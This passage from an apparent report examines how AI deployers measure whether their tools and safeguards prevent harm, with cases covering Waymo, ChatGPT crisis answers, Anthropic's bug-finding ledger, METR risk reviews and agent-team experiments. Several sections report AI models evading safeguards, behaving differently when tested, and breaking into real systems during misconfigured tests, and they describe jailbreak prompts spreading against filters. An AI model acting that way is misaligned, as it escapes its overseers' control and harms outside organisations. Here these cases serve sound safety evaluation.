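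*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash reports alone cannot show which system is safer, because a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares types of crash instead, so it can cover every company that files reports, but this method cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

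Voluntary disclosure also favours companies with good results, because a company whose cars crashed more often than human drivers could choose not to publish its mileage.

Waymo could use existing records of human driving as its comparison group, because police forces and transport agencies had been recording crashes and mileage long before driverless cars arrived. Injury crashes are also easy to count and common enough to compare after a few million miles, unlike many of the harms that AI developers try to prevent. Nobody has kept similar records of those harms.

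Finally, Waymo needs permission to operate. A California State Assembly paper notes that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver. Waymo has to convince the DMV that it has corrected its freeway problems before it can return. That gives the company a strong reason to collect and publish evidence of safety, though its permit does not depend on a particular crash rate. Waymo decides whether new software is ready using tests and safety criteria before release, and treats the crash comparison as a check afterwards.

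IIHS president David Harkey considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. If regulators required every company to report its driverless miles by city and road type, researchers could calculate each company's crash rate, and a separate rate for freeways.

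## Safety measures of AI developers

AI developers use safeguards such as filters, crisis responses and monitoring to reduce harm from their systems. To know what a safeguard achieves, they need to estimate how much harm would occur without it. OpenAI's figures on crisis responses, Anthropic's list of software flaws and METR's reviews of catastrophic risk are useful evidence, but none provides that estimate.

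### Having a safeguard and preventing harm

A safeguard is counterfactually effective if it reduces harm in use. A developer can show that a safeguard exists, or that it works in a test, without showing this.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to break into a computer network, and one in ten of those who get instructions goes on to do it. Without a filter, there would be 100 break-ins. A filter that blocks 99% of such requests in a test would block 990 of these. But if 900 of the people it turned away find instructions elsewhere, 910 people still have them, and there are 91 break-ins, 9% fewer than without the filter.

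A developer can also have a safeguard that does not run on some chats. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The earlier chats are in a sense a comparison group without the safeguard. But contractors are unlikely to resemble people who want to build a weapon, so even if none of the chats did any harm, Anthropic would learn little about what the filters prevent elsewhere.

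### Better answers to people in crisis

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating ChatGPT's answers and advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results of the update.

| Subject of conversation | Change in undesired answers in real use, compared with the August 2025 model | Change in undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
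|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | −65% | −39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about −80% | −42% | 50% and 97% |

Every figure compares the answers of one version of the model with those of another. The size of the improvement depends heavily on who or what judges the answers. In the automated tests of emotional reliance, unacceptable answers fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction, while clinicians found a 42% reduction. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the previous GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of answers, when two people choosing at random between two verdicts would agree on half.

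OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the scores do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary ones. The first column comes from real conversations and is the closest to evidence from use, but it is a before-and-after comparison. It also depends on software to find very rare conversations among ordinary ones. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and warns that small differences in method can change such estimates a lot.

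In all these comparisons, OpenAI measured the answers against its own guides to good behaviour, which it had also used to train the model. The improvement in the answers is probably real, since clinicians saw it too. But the figures do not show whether fewer users harmed themselves or more got help, because a user may ignore an excellent answer or phone a friend despite a poor one. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult likewise found better-rated decisions but no clear effect on recovery.

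The figures also do not show whether people in distress are better off with ChatGPT than without it. Some would otherwise have called a helpline or confided in a relative, and others would have told nobody.

### Testing a crisis response by staggering its release

OpenAI could measure how its next update affects users by releasing it to accounts in random order. The same software would look for signs of suicidal intent in accounts with the update and in those still waiting for it, and researchers would follow each user from the first message it flagged. They should not start from later messages, because a more sympathetic model might lead people to disclose more, which would make the two groups of flagged users differ.

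0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people, so a large company could find enough of them for a trial. Suppose 1% of flagged users would need hospital treatment for self-harm over the following three months, and the update lowers this to 0.9%. The sample-size rule then requires about 150,000 flagged users in each group. Deaths are much harder to study. If one flagged user in 10,000 would die by suicide and the update prevents a tenth of those deaths, the trial needs about 15 million in each group.

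Collecting the outcomes would be the hardest part. OpenAI's logs do not record who went to hospital, so researchers would have to survey users or, with their consent, link accounts to health records. People in the worst condition may be the least likely to answer a survey, and those who stop using ChatGPT could have recovered or died.

It would also be unethical for a company to withhold a helpline number, or the correction of a known dangerous failure, to obtain a comparison group. Randomising which users wait for an update is easier to justify when engineers are releasing it gradually anyway. But a three-week delay allows only a three-week comparison, which is too short to detect most effects on health.

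A trial comparing two reasonable responses would avoid some of this difficulty. Clinicians may disagree, for example, about whether the model should give a helpline number immediately or first ask what has happened. OpenAI could randomise users between the two for much longer, since nobody would know which group was getting the worse one. An independent board would still need the power to stop the trial, and the company would have to decide how to get users' consent before they are in crisis.

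### Software flaws found and fixed

AI-assisted bug-finding is a safeguard against attacks on other people's software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and security researchers access to its Mythos model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and publishes a ledger of some of its findings.

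Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed the ledger as it stood on November 2, 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives this breakdown:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
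| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not listed in the public ledger | 30,617 |
| Total | 37,966 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, or 4% of the listed findings that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings between September 8 and November 2, but only 15 more fixes.

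People have to check the findings, and they cannot keep up. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It has since offered maintainers a tool to request scans and check the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked for all findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that rate may cover only findings its staff had already checked.

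The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and noted that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products without announcing them. Anthropic reported that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

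A patch may not make the software safe either. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route an attacker could use without breaking something else. The flaws were unusually complex, so models may do better on simpler ones. Still, counting such patches as fixes would overstate the protection they provide.

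### What would show fewer attacks

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. That may be right, but the count would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers discovered them. Hospitals face the same problem when they evaluate alerts for patient deterioration.

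The counterfactual also depends on who else would have found the flaw. Garrity suspects that many of the duplicates are flaws that others found and fixed while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, those reports added little protection. Reporting a flaw that only attackers would otherwise have found adds far more protection, but no one can identify such flaws from the ledger.

To estimate the effect, Anthropic could scan projects in random order, and researchers could compare how often attackers exploited flaws in scanned projects and in those still waiting. Anthropic has already scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and some projects have to wait anyway because it cannot check all its findings at once. If attackers exploit a flaw in 2% of projects each year and scanning halves this, the comparison needs about 2,400 projects in each group by the sample-size rule.

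Attackers may also move to unscanned projects, as criminals may move to the next street when police target one. The scanned projects would then be attacked less often than the others even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. To detect this, researchers could randomise whole groups of similar programs, so that an attacker who wants a flaw in a video player, for example, finds that the common ones have either all been scanned or are all waiting to be scanned.

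A before-and-after count of attacks would be even less reliable. Attackers can also use AI, so the count may rise even if bug-finding prevents many attacks. It may also rise if companies get better at noticing attacks.

A faster alternative is to hire independent testers to attack scanned and unscanned software after six months, without telling them which is which. If they need much longer to break into the scanned software, scanning has probably made attacks harder. This test does not provide evidence from actual use, but unlike a count of patches, it measures whether flaws remain.

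### Low risk, but for which reason?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR staff reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They tentatively agreed with the rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims its developer intends.

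The review was fairly brief and relied solely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR (2025) had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory be doing misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which separately assessed the August 2026 report, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

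The reason for a low risk matters because it determines whether the risk will stay low. The chance of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model is

P(it tries) × P(it could succeed without safeguards) × P(the safeguards fail),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Two hypothetical companies can reach the same product in very different ways.

| | Company A | Company B |
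|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model tries | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it could succeed without safeguards | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk if the company had no safeguards | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk if a new model could succeed half the time | 1 in 40 | 1 in 20,000 |

Both companies can correctly report a risk of 1 in 100,000 and will almost certainly have no incidents on record. But Company B's safeguards prevent nearly all of the risk, while Company A's prevent half of a risk that was already tiny, and its next model could be dangerous. The last row may understate the risk for both companies, because a more capable model could also be better at evading safeguards.

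This attribution problem resembles the one in hospitals that introduced an alert, staff training and a response team together. Developers can reduce it by testing each factor separately. They can measure what a model can do with the safeguards switched off, and have people or other models try to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates its claims about capabilities, misalignment and mitigation. It rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as only "somewhat likely" to be. All such results are harder to apply to real use because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

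### What no catastrophes can prove

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much such a record proves. If each trial has a chance p of a bad event, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

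(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a safeguard that withstands n independent attacks has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The limit is about 1% after 300 attacks and 0.01% after 30,000.

The upper limit on a model's rate of catastrophe depends on what counts as a trial. If each week is a trial, a model used for 50 weeks without a catastrophe has a rate below 6% per week. If each conversation is a trial and people had a billion of them in that time, the rate is below three per billion conversations. The second limit looks far more reassuring, but it holds only if the conversations are independent. They are not independent if one hidden fault could affect all of them, or if the model misbehaves only in a situation that has not yet arisen.

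The rule also fails when opponents adapt. Suppose testers try 1,000 different prompts against a filter and none gets through. If attackers chose prompts in the same way, fewer than about 0.3% of their attempts would succeed. But an attacker who finds one prompt that works will use it every time and share it with others, and the success rate can rise from almost nothing to almost 100% in a day. However many tests they have already run, testers need to test again to learn whether the filter withstands the new prompt.

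Even with independent trials and no opponent, the limit is too weak for catastrophes. A million uneventful uses show that the rate is below three per million. If people use the system a million times a day, that still allows nearly three catastrophes a day. To show that the chance of a catastrophe in the next billion uses is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about three trillion uneventful uses. At a constant rate of use, it would have to run the unchanged system for 3,000 times as long as those billion uses would take.

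An AI developer cannot wait for enough catastrophes to measure whether its safeguards prevent them, and it cannot deploy a model without safeguards to see how many more would occur. Waymo, by contrast, can compare its cars with human drivers because injury crashes are common enough to count.

### Component tests and near misses

A reasonable reply is that AI developers, like aviation engineers, can learn enough without waiting for disasters, by testing each safeguard and studying incidents that almost became serious. Aircraft makers bend wings until they break and fire birds into engines, and airlines collect reports from pilots who nearly collided. No randomised trial has compared flights with and without these precautions, yet few people doubt that the precautions work.

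Testing safeguards separately can provide assurance that testing the whole system cannot. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. Confirming that joint rate directly would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure, whereas a few thousand attempts are enough to measure each safeguard.

Two safeguards may not fail independently. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If half of the attempts that defeat the first safeguard also defeat the second, both fail once in 200 attempts, which is 50 times as often. Two filters built on the same language model might well share weaknesses. Aircraft engineers also worry about shared causes of failure, but they have studied their components for decades, and hazards such as bird strikes don't adapt to get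 around safeguards as human attackers can.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and show how a disaster might start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and had internet access. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. The incidents revealed a specific fault to correct, which a calculation based on a record without incidents could not have done.

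Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows that a clean record can be unreliable. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts with internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

The rule of three would put the rate of further incidents in that last search below about one in 160 million if every transcript counted as a trial. But most of the transcripts may come from settings where a model had no internet access and could not have broken into anything, and such transcripts are not trials. Undetected incidents also raise the limit. If a search of n trials finds only a share s of the incidents, the limit becomes 3/(ns), so missing half of them doubles it.

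The number of near misses is also a poor measure of safety over time. A company that encourages reporting may record more of them while becoming safer, just as police may record more burglaries after victims start to trust them. Nobody knows how many AI near misses to expect for each catastrophe. The reports are useful for finding faults, but developers cannot use them to measure how much harm a safeguard prevents.

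### Safety arrangements for teams of AI agents

Some component tests measure a counterfactual, but only in simulation. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Each team had a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent, then added different safety arrangements to the teams. They ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

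In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs $1,445 on average, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how much safety to give up.

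Software built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than software built by single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but there Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer that tested only single agents, or only one task, would have learned little about how its teams would behave.

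The table shows the results of the sepsis task for all five models. The last column gives the share of each gain that the researchers could explain by whether agents tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
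| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change anyone's code. Without one, agents often kept to their own part of the program and ignored problems elsewhere or left them to others. The safety document, in which the manager set out safety requirements at the start, seems instead to have made agents more cautious in their own part.

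Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A developer could truthfully report that an agent reviews all work, even though the reviews might prevent little harm.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and judge whether agents had noticed and fixed problems, but they first told it how many sepsis cases the software had missed. It had to quote evidence for each judgement, but knowing the result could still have influenced its judgements. Testing, noticing and fixing also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

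Catching more sepsis cases is not always better, since software that treated every patient would catch them all at four times the target cost. Srinivasan and colleagues took a single agent's choice as the right balance between cases caught and cost, which is a judgement about what counts as safe. They tested only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

A developer that uses many agent teams could repeat the comparison in its own work by giving a random half of the teams a safety lead and a safety document. Reviewers who do not know which teams received these should then inspect the finished work for serious faults. The number of faults that teams report themselves would be a poor measure, because a good safety lead would report more of them.

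## Why deployers seldom measure, and when they do

Researchers have run randomised trials in six of the nine cases, so it is usually possible to measure what an AI tool achieves. But the organisations using the tools seldom led those trials, and few results are known to have changed what they did. The explanation that fits the most cases is that deployers bear the cost of a study but others get most of the benefit.

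| AI tool | Who paid for it | Who evaluated it | Did a baseline exist? | Strongest design | Did the result change practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography software | Insurers (US), public funds (Sweden) | Publicly funded researchers | Yes, cancer registries | Randomised trial | Unclear; the separate US fee ended, perhaps for other reasons |
| Hospital alerts | Hospitals | Hospital and university researchers | Yes, patient records | Randomised trial | Not known |
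| Language models in clinics | Clinics and hospitals | Researchers, some with OpenAI's support | In part | Randomised trial | One US health system extended its AI scribe |
| Predictive policing | Police departments | Researchers, including a vendor's founders | Yes, recorded crime | Randomised trial | Los Angeles made changes after an inspector's review, not a trial |
| Dropout predictions | Wisconsin's education department | Outside researchers | Yes, graduation records | Regression discontinuity | The state withdrew the tool but did not mention the study |
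| AI tutors | Mostly schools and universities | University researchers and Google | Yes, earlier test scores | Randomised trial | Not known |
| Office and coding assistants | Employers | Microsoft, METR, government departments | Rarely | Randomised trial | Not known |
| Driverless cars | Waymo | Waymo and IIHS | Yes, police crash records | Comparison with human crash rates | California acted on freeway incidents, not on the crash comparison |
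| AI developers' safeguards | Developers | Developers and outside reviewers | Not for most harms | Before-and-after comparison in use, experiments in simulation | Not known |

Deployers were most likely to support a trial when they controlled who got the tool and still had a decision to make. The University of Maryland's provost wanted a trial before offering an assistant to 40,000 students. Swedish screening sites needed to know whether one radiologist with AI could safely replace two.

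### What a trial is worth to one hospital

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that costs $1.5 million over three years, and a trial of it would cost $300,000. There is a 40% chance that the tool is useless. If the trial showed this, there is a 25% chance that the hospital would cancel. The trial's expected value to the hospital is

0.40 × 0.25 × $1,500,000 = $150,000.

The hospital would spend $300,000 to save $150,000 on average, so a manager who looks only at the budget should refuse. But if 500 similar hospitals would respond to the result the same way, the trial is worth $75 million, or 250 times its cost. Each hospital does best if another one pays for the trial and publishes the result.

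The calculation assumes the hospital gets the result before spending anything on the tool. If the result comes after a year, only $1 million is left to save and the trial's value falls to $100,000. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients. A useless alert can distract nurses or replace something that works, so the trial is worth more than its expected savings.

The seller's incentives can be worse, because the $75 million that the hospitals would save is revenue the seller would lose. A favourable result, which has a 60% chance, would have to bring in about 83 new customers to make up for that loss. A company with a new product and few customers may gain from a trial, but one that already supplies most of the market has little to gain.

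US insurers paid for computer-aided mammography whether or not it helped, so clinics had no financial reason to find out. The companies that did support strong studies were mostly trying to establish new products. Microsoft randomised Copilot licences when Copilot was new, and Waymo needs permission to operate.

Public agencies also measure little, and lost revenue can't explain why. A law passed in 2018 requires US federal agencies to publish evaluation plans, but *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) found that the plans hardly mention AI. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affect people's rights, including facial recognition, but its evaluation plan for 2025 covers none of them. Congress provided no dedicated money for the evaluations, and the Treasury, which has more than 100,000 staff, employs fewer than five full-time evaluators.

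Many deployers therefore depend on outside researchers, who also have little incentive to measure effectiveness. Wilder and Zhou point out that conferences on AI for social impact give the most credit for putting a technically new system into use. Researchers gain less from finding out whether the system helped anyone, or from advising a charity to use a simple existing method.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

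The 25% chance of cancelling is plausible because organisations often fail to act on trials they have run themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. The cities and the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, had tested letters and emails that encouraged people to do things such as pay a fine on time. City staff helped design the messages, which were cheap and had already passed legal and political checks.

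The cities later adopted only 27% of the messages they had tested. They adopted 10 of the 33 that clearly worked (30%) and 10 of the other 40 (25%). With so few trials, the real gap between these rates could plausibly be as large as 26 percentage points. Cities also adopted the messages with the largest effects somewhat more often. Still, the results affected adoption much less than the researchers and practitioners surveyed had predicted.

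Adoption depended far more on whether the city already sent a similar message. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 messages that revised an existing letter or email, but only 6 of the 52 that were new. When they did not adopt a new message, they stopped sending any message at all. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia, since changing the wording of a routine letter is easy but starting a new routine takes staff and attention. Staff recalled the result correctly in 14 of 15 cases, so forgetting does not seem to be the reason. When asked what would help, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

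Letters are much simpler than AI systems, and cities that volunteer for trials may be unusually interested in evidence. Inertia probably matters at least as much for AI tools, but it often keeps them in use. An alert already in a hospital's record system stays there until someone removes it. More than 90% of US digital mammography facilities kept their software even after several critical studies.

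A deployer can make a trial more useful by deciding in advance what result would end the contract. If doing so raised the hospital's chance of cancelling a useless tool from 25% to 50%, the trial would be worth $300,000, enough to cover its cost.

### Missing baselines, attribution and small samples

Deployers sometimes have no baseline because nobody measured the work before they deployed AI. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* explains that a tool may make a new activity possible, or replace a subjective one that is hard to measure. This explanation fits office assistants and AI developers' safeguards, but not Wisconsin, which had years of graduation records, or hospitals and police forces, which record deaths and crimes anyway. A randomly assigned comparison group also removes much of the need for a baseline, although earlier data make the estimate more precise.

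Comparing results with historical figures can make a deployer overconfident. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an AI tool that helped staff in Colorado establish the facts of benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and the results were better than historical figures, but it saved no time compared with the control group. Without that group, Colorado could easily have concluded that the tool worked.

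It can also be hard to tell whether a model caused an effect. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) warn in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that organisations can credit a model with effects that come from workflows or staff incentives. Several hospitals introduced alerts along with training or response teams, then reported the fall in deaths. The difficulty of attribution did not stop them from measuring, so it better explains why some studies are weak than why others were never done.

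Low statistical power is a better reason for a small deployer not to measure. A single mammography clinic would need decades to find out whether software helps it detect more cancers, and even Penda's 16 clinics had too few clinicians to measure a realistic effect on recovery. But many deployers are large enough. The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, and Wisconsin could have run a trial with about 13,000 students.

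Deployers can also lose their comparison group, as METR did when programmers refused to work without AI. This happens only once people depend on a tool, so it cannot explain why employers did not measure the tool's effect when they bought their first licences.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Some contracts forbid customers from testing what they buy. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to license a generative AI platform under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests the seller may not have cared much about the clause.

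*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the terms of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. Five others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restrict competitive uses in language that might also cover benchmarking. A hospital that compares its patients' outcomes is not competing with OpenAI, so these terms probably deter independent testers more than deployers.

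Restrictions on publishing may do more damage, because most of a trial's value goes to other organisations. *Investigation reveals ‘gag clauses’ built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Politico obtained 11 contracts for electronic health records, ten of which had clauses that could stop hospitals from disclosing much of what they knew about using the software. A hospital under such a contract could measure the effect of an alert and still be unable to warn others.

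No study in the nine cases is known to have failed because of a contract. This is only weak evidence that contracts don't matter, since a study that a contract prevents is never published. Researchers at the University of Michigan did publish a critical test of Epic's sepsis model, so contract restrictions have not prevented every critical study.

Outside reviewers of AI developers are in a weaker position than most customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have substantial power over the terms. Anthropic, for instance, could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report.

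### Is it wrong to withhold the tool?

A deployer may feel it is unethical to deny some people a tool that could help them. This objection is strong when good evidence already shows that the tool works, or when someone is in immediate danger.

For most of the tools, nobody knew beforehand which group would be better off. Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in their exam than students without one. In Nanjing, a few more patients died with kidney alerts than without them, though that may have been chance. A hospital that uses an untested alert for every patient is also experimenting on them, but it learns very little.

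Ethics boards have accepted randomisation when the stakes were high. The Swedish authority allowed the mammography trial without written consent, and very few women opted out. Ethical objections are even weaker for office software or a choice between two police maps. They are weakest when there are too few licences for everyone, because some people have to wait anyway.

Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers have a different obligation because field experiments affect people directly. They should design and analyse these experiments carefully enough for society to learn as much as possible from the participants' contribution. By that standard, a trial too small to detect any plausible benefit is hard to justify, even if everyone in it consents.

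### Software that changes before the trial ends

A deployer may reasonably doubt that a two-year trial of a language model is worth running if the seller will replace the model before the trial ends. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 publications, of which only 84 were randomised trials. Where they could identify the model, the typical trial tested one released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. Among those trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and half did not specify the version.

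Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the length of the trial. When they looked only at model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. This comparison offers limited reassurance because it includes only 22 trials, and a slow trial is more likely to end up in the discontinued group because its model goes out of date while it runs. The researchers also appear to measure a model's age from the latest release in its family, so a trial that used an early version of GPT-4 could look up to date.

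Other evidence does suggest that researchers often start with an old model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in many fields. The models in the typical paper were already behind the best available when they were tested. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read gave one, but the gap remained among papers that gave a date.

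The software can also change during a trial without the deployer noticing. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while its release notes recorded ten changes to the model behind it. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies document how customers can request a fixed version. None of them lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one described in the company's published safety tests.

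Using a fixed version solves part of the problem. A deployer deciding whether to keep paying for a service can also randomise access to the whole service, including its updates. Wisconsin retrained its dropout model every year, and researchers could still measure the effect of its risk labels. Such a measurement averages over several versions, so it may be a poor guide to the latest one.

Software changes make trials of language models harder to plan and interpret, but they do not explain why older tools went untested. US clinics used computer-aided mammography for more than a decade before the largest comparison appeared.

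### When skipping a trial is reasonable

The same calculation that favours a shared trial of the hospital's $1.5 million tool can also show when a trial would be wasteful. If the tool cost $30,000 instead, a trial would save the hospital $3,000 on average, and even 50 hospitals together would recover only half the trial's cost. If good trials elsewhere had already reduced the chance that the $1.5 million tool is useless from 40% to 5%, another trial would be worth only about $19,000 to the hospital.

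*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends matching evaluation effort to the risk and to how much there is to learn. Ho and colleagues suggest routine performance measures for every AI project, continuing quality checks where more is at stake, and trials for the most important uses. A team doesn't need a control group if it can try a transcription tool for a month and cancel it if nobody likes it.

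Even a cheap tool can harm the people it is meant to help or take up staff time. A school may pay little for a chatbot licence, but if students learn less because of it, they lose far more than the school paid. A hospital alert takes up nurses' time however cheap the software is. Deployers should consider these effects before deciding that a tool is too cheap to test.

Deployment can also be harder to reverse than it looks. A company's contract may let it cancel its coding assistant at the end of the month, but its programmers may refuse to give it up. The option to cancel also saves money only if someone is checking whether there is a reason to cancel.

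Evidence from elsewhere is useful only if the tool and the setting are similar enough. The UK guidance advises evaluating a tool again when it moves to a new context or changes significantly. A hospital can reasonably rely on another hospital's trial if it has the same alert and a similar response team, but it should not expect the same benefit if it has no staff to answer the alerts.

### Payment tied to evidence

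Medicare was in a much better position than any clinic to find out whether computer-aided mammography worked. If it had introduced the extra payment region by region in random order, it would have been able to compare regions with and without the payment within a few years. That might have saved insurers much of what they were spending on the software.

Conditional payment would have made less difference in Wisconsin, where the state built the dropout model itself. Public authorities can also attach similar conditions to permits, for example by requiring every driverless car company to report its mileage as well as its crashes.

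Organisations may choose measures they know they will do well on. Ho and colleagues describe this happening after a 1993 law tried to link US agencies' budgets to their performance. One border security system, which selects travellers and cargo for inspection, later exceeded all its targets, but none of them concerned false alarms. A payer can reduce this risk by choosing which outcome to measure and funding a sound comparison whatever the result. It can then use the result to decide whether to keep paying for the tool.

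### Randomised rollout and the UK guidance

Randomising who gets a tool first is easiest when a deployer has to introduce it gradually anyway. It would have helped most with office assistants, because the UK government had thousands of users but no good comparison group. Los Angeles could have done something similar with its police maps. Randomising would help less with measuring rare harms, because too few of them usually occur before everyone has the tool.

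Official guidance published in August 2024 already tells UK government evaluators to consider experiments first and to rule them out only if they are infeasible or inappropriate. It also argues that many AI projects need more thorough evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because so little is known about their effects.

Two months later, twelve public bodies began a Copilot experiment that had no comparison group. The organisers may have settled on the design before the guidance appeared. The Department for Work and Pensions included staff without Copilot in its own evaluation but did not assign licences at random. These examples suggest that advice alone has limited effect. The Treasury could strengthen the advice by releasing money for a full rollout only after a department has randomised the first stage or explained why it could not.

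### Evaluation rights in contracts

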